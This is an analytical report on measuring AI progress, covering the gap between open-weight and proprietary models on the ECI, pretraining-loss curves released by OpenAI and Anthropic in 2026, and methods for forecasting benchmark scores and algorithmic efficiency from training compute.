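The top ECI score has risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap should take six months to close, but Epoch estimated four months. The 7-point gap of October 2025 should have taken more than five months, but Epoch reported three and a half.

Much of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Counting a slightly lower score as a match shortens the lag in months, but it doesn't affect the gap in points, which is just one score subtracted from the other. Under the stricter rule, the May figure is six months, about what the growth rate implies.

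The rest comes from the uneven pace of proprietary releases. The table does not account for error in the ECI scores. The scores for the first two models come from Epoch AI's study of the 2024 acceleration, and the score for Kimi K2.6 comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate.

| Open-weight model | Points behind the best model at release | Months since a proprietary model first reached its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
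| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 1.8 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 6.1 | 5 |

DeepSeek-V2 was closer in score to the best model than DeepSeek-R1 was, but its lag was far longer. GPT-4 had reached V2's level in March 2023, and proprietary models had barely improved by the time V2 was released. R1 arrived a month after OpenAI's o1 raised the top score from about 136 to 142. R1 scored 3 points below o1 but well above every model older than o1.

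A gap in months therefore depends as much on how fast proprietary models were improving as on the open-weight model. A small gap in capability can correspond to a year or more when proprietary models improve slowly, and a large gap can correspond to a few weeks when they improve quickly. Averaging doesn't remove the problem. For October 2025, Epoch averaged the gap in months over score levels and the gap in points over dates, so a long period with little progress had much more weight in the second average than in the first.

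### Distillation and unreleased models

Some open-weight models may have caught up quickly because they were trained on the outputs of leading closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion alone doesn't establish that distillation took place.

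If distillation is common, the lag partly measures how quickly open-weight developers can copy a released model, and they might need much longer to reach the same level on their own. This matters for forecasts because proprietary developers could lengthen the lag by making their models harder to copy, even if nobody's research slowed down. But how an open-weight model got its abilities makes little difference to a company deciding whether to download it or a government worried about misuse.

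Unreleased models also bias the measured lag. The ECI covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score.

Measuring from a model's announcement instead of its release can lengthen the open-weight lag by months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, and may have changed the model in between. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores slightly higher, came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after its announcement.

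Developers of open-weight models also delay release, so only the difference between their delay and that of proprietary developers distorts the comparison. If proprietary developers began keeping their best models private for six months longer, the published lag would shrink for a while even though their real lead was unchanged, because open-weight models would keep improving while the best publicly released proprietary models stayed the same.

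## Pretraining loss, the measure the reports left out

Benchmarks and the ECI measure finished models, so their scores reflect both pretraining and everything a developer does afterwards. Pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting text, measures only pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic published almost no pretraining losses for their leading models until November and December 2026. OpenAI's figures showed that loss had barely fallen between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), although benchmark scores had risen steeply.

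### What the number means

Perplexities measured on different kinds of text aren't directly comparable. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's test is about 0.99, which gives a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.7, far below Chinchilla's 7.16 on Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's test consists of computer code, where brackets, indentation and repeated names make many tokens easy to guess.

Loss also measures how well a model could compress text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor. A compression program can give short codes to the tokens that the model considers likely and longer codes to the rest. The average code length per token, in bits, is the loss divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A million tokens of OpenAI's source code would take up about 179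 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and about 137 kilobytes with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761.

Developers like loss partly because it changes smoothly. On a test such as GPQA Diamond, a model can improve a good deal before another answer changes from wrong to right, whereas loss changes with even a small shift in the probability of any token. Loss is also quick to measure, because the model only has to process existing text, and the hardware can handle many tokens at once. Claude Opus 4.5, with its reasoning on, had to generate about 2 million tokens, one at a time, to answer the GPQA Diamond questions once. Measuring loss also doesn't require anyone to choose a prompt or mark answers.

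Developers can also measure loss before post-training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team relied on loss and perplexity more than on task benchmarks. 机器之心 reports that Pachocki also argues that loss doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks and may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested.

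### Predicting GPT-4's loss

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains one of the few loss results that OpenAI published in this period. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code almost exactly matched the prediction.

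As a made-up example, suppose three small runs use a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the large run's compute, and reach losses of 3.9, 2.3 and 1.5. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 1.6 and the second by 0.8, half as much. If the pattern holds, the next two hundredfold increases will lower it by 0.4 and 0.2, so the large run should finish at 0.9. In the formula, this corresponds to a = 0.2, b = −0.15 and c = 0.7.

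The example uses only each run's compute as a share of the largest run's. OpenAI's chart also sets GPT-4's compute at 1 and shows the other runs as fractions of it, so readers can check how well the curve fits but can't tell whether GPT-4 took 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁶. OpenAI also gave no values for a, b or c.

The chart is good evidence that OpenAI could predict the loss of a very large training run, although companies are more likely to publish successful forecasts than failed ones. Predicting scores on particular tests from loss is a separate, harder problem.

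### Loss curves in open-weight reports

Developers of open-weight models have published more. Meta's papers on Llama 1 and Llama 2 plot training loss against tokens for every model size. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 plots pretraining loss to show that it never spiked. The Allen Institute released OLMo's training logs. DeepSeek's V3 report has loss curves for its tests of 8-bit training but not for the main run, and the Llama 3 paper has them for small scaling experiments but not for the 405-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's Qwen3 report has no loss curve.

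These curves are useful for checking whether a run was stable, or whether a model was still improving when training stopped. They are much less useful for comparing models, because each developer measures the loss on its own training text and with its own tokenizer. In English, Llama 3's tokens contain 24% more text than Llama 2's, so if both models predicted the same passage equally well, Llama 3's loss per token would be 24% higher.

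Outsiders can avoid this problem when the base model's weights are public. They can run several models on the same new text and divide each model's total loss by the number of characters. For proprietary models, they have to wait for the developer to publish.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI published its pretraining losses on November 22, 2026, because Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits to AI progress based partly on this measure. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The release covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that was kept out of training.

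The table combines losses from 机器之心 and from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives each model's score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
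| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | – |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The size of the change depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR puts it at between 4 and 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

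The loss fell by an average of 0.022 a year, but unevenly. It fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with steady improvement resuming at GPT-5.3. The exception between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

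### Is the break in 2026 real?

The test may exaggerate the change. OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the old scale. OpenAI would then have made more progress before 2026 than the chart shows, and the later acceleration would be smaller. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain the fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 afterwards.

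The choice of text is another concern. A developer that adds more code to its training data will get a lower loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this objection and also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's improvement is confined to code, although Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's own models.

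The acceleration, if it is real, may have come from AI tools making OpenAI's researchers much more productive. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly with computing capacity it already had. The timing fits well, since METR's line bends in February. If so, the rate since then is partly a one-time recovery and may not last.

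### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve. The table gives the main figures that 机器之心 reports. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the usual name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
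| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
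| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November 2026. Much of that change depends on the unreleased models. Fable 5.2, the best released model, is only 0.013 below Mythos Preview. According to Techkoll, METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic made more progress before 2026, so its earlier trend was already steeper.

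Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but the two models' AECI scores are only 3 points apart. The losses aren't directly comparable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company tests its models on its own code, and Hamza Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) adds that the companies use different units. The unit alone can make a large difference, since a loss of 0.76 per token is the same as 0.19 per character if tokens average four characters.

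Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and only with care. If one company's code is more predictable, its models have less room to improve, so the same progress in pretraining would reduce its loss by less. Comparing the ratio of each company's recent rate to its earlier rate is fairer than comparing the rates themselves, because the ratio doesn't depend on the unit.

A developer's training choices can also raise the loss without making the final product worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples are changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero, but it could still be very capable. Comparing the losses of one company's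 models is safer, provided the company trained them in similar ways.

### Equal loss, different scores

Kaplan used these figures to argue that much of what makes models capable does not show up in their loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the AECI. o3's loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but its score is 22 points higher. At the ECI's average growth rate since April 2024, a 22-point gain would take about 17 months, but OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also share a single loss value, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

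Equal losses suggest that the models in each group share a base model or have very similar ones. In that case the comparison is close to a controlled experiment, with nearly the same pretraining and different post-training. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The loss test can't measure that skill because the model has to predict the next token of an existing text immediately. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki noted in a post that written reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

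GPT-4.5 shows the opposite pattern, with a lower loss than o3 but an AECI score 12 points lower. OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the reasoning training that o3 received, and with that training it might well have beaten o3. Its better pretraining still seems to have helped, since it scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also lacked that training. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of capability but doesn't set a maximum. A base model with a low loss should at least make a fairly good product, and post-training can add much more.

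Anthropic was arguing against OpenAI's proposal and supplied the capability scores itself, so its choice of examples deserves some scrutiny. But the losses for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's score for o1 agrees with the score of about 142 in Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which could favor Claude in comparisons between the companies. This difference should have much less effect on comparisons of models from the same company.

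The newest figures contain a smaller example that doesn't depend on reasoning being new. Anthropic's unreleased model of August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but scores 1.6 points lower, a gap that could be noise. Scores generally rise as loss falls in Anthropic's 2026 models, so the two measures do move together when both stages of training are improving.

### How much progress the loss misses

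Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 an ECI score of 152, about 25 points above GPT-4o's AECI score. If the two scales are as close as they appear, OpenAI gained those 25 points with little change in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

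OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024 when the growth of the top ECI score roughly doubled, so better text prediction can't have been the main cause of the acceleration at OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration was mostly OpenAI's and coincided with its first reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of progress didn't roughly double until late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic a made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, but later. The data are sparse, but his account fits the scores, which rose more slowly from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet than from GPT-4o to o3.

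The puzzle is reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index began rising faster. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a possible reason on December 5. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Better use of long answers could have driven scores before 2026, and better text prediction could have contributed more afterwards, leaving the total growth rate about the same. This explanation remains a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

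Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens without any change in loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's tokenizer-independent loss. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

| Growth in ECI score | Points a year | Interval |
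| --- | --- | --- |
| At a fixed loss | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95%) |
| Best open-weight models | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90%) |

The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half the progress of open-weight models came from something other than lower loss.

This doesn't establish that post-training produced half the progress, because the release date in Ivanov's formula captures everything that changed over time, including training on material that resembles the benchmarks. Such training can raise scores with little effect on the loss for ordinary text. But Ivanov included only reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out their initial improvement over models that answer immediately. The share of progress that loss doesn't capture could therefore be larger for the whole period from 2023 to 2025. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to proprietary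 models.

Pretraining methods can improve while loss stays flat, because a developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model instead of aiming for a lower loss. GPT-4o has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, but OpenAI sold access to it for much less, which suggests that it cost less to run. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) says he would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Without it, outsiders have only partial clues, such as Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

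## Predicting benchmark scores from scale

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal code almost exactly, but scores on the tasks most people care more about, such as writing a working program or answering a science question, are harder to forecast. Developers have had some success forecasting these scores for their own models because they can train small versions with the same data and methods. Outsiders have to use published models that differ in much more than compute, so their forecasts are less reliable. Outsiders also use published models to estimate algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute it takes to reach a given score as methods and data improve.

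### GPT-4 and HumanEval

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of its results on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI based them on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used this formula:

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^−k

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 1% to 10% on one problem counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

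In a made-up example, the left side of the formula is 4 for a model with a millionth of the final compute and 2 for a model with a thousandth. A thousandfold increase halved it, so the formula predicts 1 for the full-size model. The values 4, 2 and 1 correspond to geometric mean pass rates of 2%, 14% and 37%. A geometric mean can be far below the ordinary average. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have an average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. OpenAI was therefore not forecasting the 67.0% it later reported for GPT-4 on HumanEval.

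OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI writes that the forecasts were almost as good for the other groups except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It doesn't say by how much. It also warns that a larger model can do worse on an individual problem, so the formula describes only averages.

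The formula works only if every model solves every problem at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It therefore can't predict when a model will first do something that no small model can. Trends can also reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, OpenAI's earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

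### Llama 3's two-step forecast

Meta had a similar problem with multiple-choice tests. Its small runs used at most 10²² FLOP, about 1/3,800 of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and models that small may do little better than guessing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a forecast in two steps:

1. Fit a straight line relating training compute to the loss on correct answers, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. This loss can fall steadily even while the model still picks the wrong option.
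2. Fit an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, using the small runs and the Llama 2 models.

Suppose the largest small run has a loss of 1.10 on a four-option test, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.10. The large model has 3,800 times as much compute, or 3.58 tenfold steps, so its loss should be 0.74. If the curve gives 32% accuracy at a loss of 1.10 and 97% at 0.74, the forecast is 97%, even though the largest small run barely beat guessing. (These numbers are invented, because Meta shows its own only in a chart.)

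Meta's published example is ARC Challenge, the harder part of a school science test. The forecast slightly underestimated the score of the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta calls this an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, but that applies mainly to the first step, which predicts loss from compute. The second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, also used data from Llama 2 70B, a model trained with about 84 times the compute of the largest of the small runs. Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer, so Meta had to assume that the same loss would mean the same accuracy for both generations.

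ARC Challenge is also an easy test of a forecast. After post-training, even the 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.4%, and the largest scored 96.9%. Near the top of the curve, errors in the predicted loss have little effect on the predicted accuracy. In the made-up example, if each step lowered the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.10, accuracy would drop only from 97% to 95%. The same error halfway up the curve would change the forecast by about 10 points. GPQA, on which the largest model scored 51.1%, would have been a much harder test of the method.

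Meta used the same small runs to choose the size of its largest model. At each of several compute budgets, it trained models of different sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses, and took the lowest point as the best size for that budget. It then extrapolated the trend in these best sizes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

The parabolas became flatter as the compute budget grew, so Meta expected a slightly wrong model size to have little effect on performance, and it chose 405 billion parameters. The refitted Chinchilla formula supports this. With the same compute, a model with 600 billion parameters trained on 10.5 trillion tokens would have a predicted loss within 0.001 of Llama 3.1 405B's. That is roughly the split that Meta's rounded formula gives, so the conflict between Meta's two figures for the optimum matters little in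 practice.

DeepSeek's scaling study for its first language model found that the best split of compute between model size and training data also depends on data quality. A ratio derived from one company's text may therefore be wrong for another company.

### Forecasts from published models

Few outsiders can afford to train dozens of models, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, then looked for weighted combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which emphasize reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

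They used these three combined scores as a measure of capability, and linked it to compute and to new tasks:

capability = θ × log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β × capability + α

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute, but β and α are the same for every family. Equally capable models from different families should therefore do about equally well on the new task.

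Ruan and colleagues fitted the second relationship to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. With more models to compare, the jumps looked like steep but smooth curves. Capability predicted them much better than compute did. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions were still accurate when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

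These predictions mostly infer one score from others. Predicting how well Llama 3.1 405B would unscramble words required its results on the standard tests. The method is useful for estimating a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheaper ones. For example, it used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's results on tasks that require many successive actions. Forecasting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet would also require knowing how efficiently its developer turns compute into capability.

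Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that Ruan and colleagues' method has too many separate coefficients, which makes its predictions weak. In their version, each family has its own starting level, but extra parameters and tokens help every family equally:

skill = family's starting level + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ log N log D

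N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The study applied its method to 285 models in 170 families, using 12 benchmarks and four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. The method gives a 95% range for each prediction, and nearly all the ranges for withheld models contained the actual score. The withheld models, such as Llama 3 70B, had smaller relatives in the data, so the test covered only predictions for larger models in known families. The ranges were wide for GPQA and MuSR because scores on them don't rise consistently with model size.

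The best balance between model size and training data also varied by skill. Extra tokens helped mathematics more than extra parameters did, while extra parameters helped common sense more. For a budget of 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, Cai and colleagues calculate that the best model for mathematics would have 0.7 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens, while the best for common sense would have 71 billion parameters and train on 150 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule would give about 23 billion parameters and 460 billion tokens. Both of the token counts that Cai and colleagues calculate are at the limits they set, so the direction of the difference is more believable than the exact numbers.

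### What a given amount of compute can achieve

A developer with a fixed amount of compute may want to know what benchmark scores a good model can reach with it. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues estimated this with an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute, which only the top 2% of models should exceed. The table gives their estimates for models pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V2 used.

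| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

They chose the top 2% instead of the single highest score because one score can be misleading. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

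For later models, the curves had only about a fifth less error than a flat limit that ignored compute. One likely reason is that many of the models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and similarly sized models, so their compute doesn't vary much.

The curves are also more useful for some tests than for others. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, so post-training added little there, but they were far below it on MATH and IFEval. Over the period, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have missed most of the progress in mathematics.

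### Why studies disagree about reliability

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that scores improved predictably on only 39% of tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, concluded that accuracy follows training compute directly, by a formula much like OpenAI's:

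−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Existing results on 46 tasks | 130 new training runs, 12 popular benchmarks |
| Predictor | Loss on a chosen set of text | Training compute |
| Training data | Several datasets | One fixed mix of web text, code and mathematics |
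| Standard for success | Scores close to a straight line after transforming the loss | Small errors when predicting larger runs |
| Result | 18 tasks met the standard | Average error of 2.0 points |

Krajewski and colleagues, mostly at Apple, fitted their formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In their comparison, this direct method missed by 1.5 points on average, while two-step forecasts like Meta's missed by 4.4 to 4.7. They argue that an error in the predicted loss grows when the second step converts it to accuracy. They also say that two-step curves often fit the small runs better, but in their own paper those curves fit worse on average.

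Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Lourie and colleagues treated a sudden improvement as a failure, because a straight line can't describe it. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula that can follow an S-shape, and fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. They also trained on code and mathematics. When they repeated the experiment with C4, a set of ordinary web pages, their models did no better than chance on coding and mathematics tests. Anyone who included those results would have found no trend.

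Lourie and colleagues show that these trends are sensitive to experimental details. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses were too similar. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, models trained on one dataset looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code.

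Both studies used models from controlled experiments. Outsiders who combine models from different developers have an additional problem, because compute is no longer the main difference between them. Here is a made-up example:

| Training compute, in FLOP | Older family | Newer family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | – | 50% |
| 10²² | 40% | 60% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 70% |
| 10²⁴ | 60% | – |

Within each family, ten times the compute adds exactly 10 points to the benchmark score. A single line fitted to all six models rises by only 4.5 points for each tenfold increase and misses some scores by 13 points, so compute looks like a poor predictor even though it predicts perfectly once the family is known. Allowing for differences between families, as Cai and colleagues do, solves this problem for families with several published models but doesn't help much with the first model from a new developer.

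The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of pass rates and found them useful if the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI and Meta extrapolated further and still got good results, but each chose which forecasts to chart.

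On this evidence, a developer can make useful forecasts for its next model if the data and methods stay the same and small models already do better than guessing. An outsider who doesn't know the developer's methods shouldn't expect errors as small as 2 points.

### From falling compute to algorithmic efficiency

The differences between families can themselves measure progress. If a newer model reaches an older model's score with less compute, its developer has found a more efficient way to train it. The annual gain is

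(C_old ÷ C_new)^(1/t)

where C_old and C_new are the amounts of compute that the same score took at two dates, and t is the number of years between them. Ruan and colleagues provide one way to compare models whose scores differ. They convert each model's results into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match them, and dividing that by the model's actual compute gives its efficiency relative to Llama 2.

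Ho and colleagues used their combined capability scale instead of a single benchmark, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ one year later and 2.8 × 10²³ two years later. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The estimated efficiency gain depends heavily on how an analyst counts compute. Meta reports an MMLU score of 68.9% for Llama 2 70B and 69.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, released a year later. By the 6ND formula, training the two models took 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so efficiency seems to have improved only 1.2-fold. But Meta trained the smaller model far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which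 makes the gain about 6.4-fold. This is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but the match is a coincidence, since one pair of models is weak evidence.

The estimated gain also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.5% on GSM8K, compared with 56.8% for Llama 2 70B, so an estimate based on GSM8K would show a much larger gain. Some of that gain may come from training on similar problems, which explained most of the apparent efficiency gains that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured.

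### Which models set the rate

Estimates of efficiency often track the model that reached each performance level with the least compute, so a few unusual models can have a large effect. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, did about as well as Llama 2 70B on GSM1k. If it trained on no more tokens than the much larger Llama model, it needed less than a 25th of the compute. But that figure excludes the compute used for the OpenAI models that generated much of the early Phi models' training text.

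Including models like Phi-2 makes sense for estimating how cheaply others can reproduce an existing ability, which matters for misuse or price competition. It makes less sense for estimating how much a frontier developer gains from better methods, because that developer has no stronger model to learn from. The rate of gain at the frontier is probably lower, though it is unclear by how much.

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues' results also fit poorly with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency on every test. Such a gain should have quickly raised the score attainable with a fixed amount of compute, but the limits for tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA still held for models released up to March 2026. On the hardest level of MATH, the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of compute, and smaller ones showed little sign of improvement.

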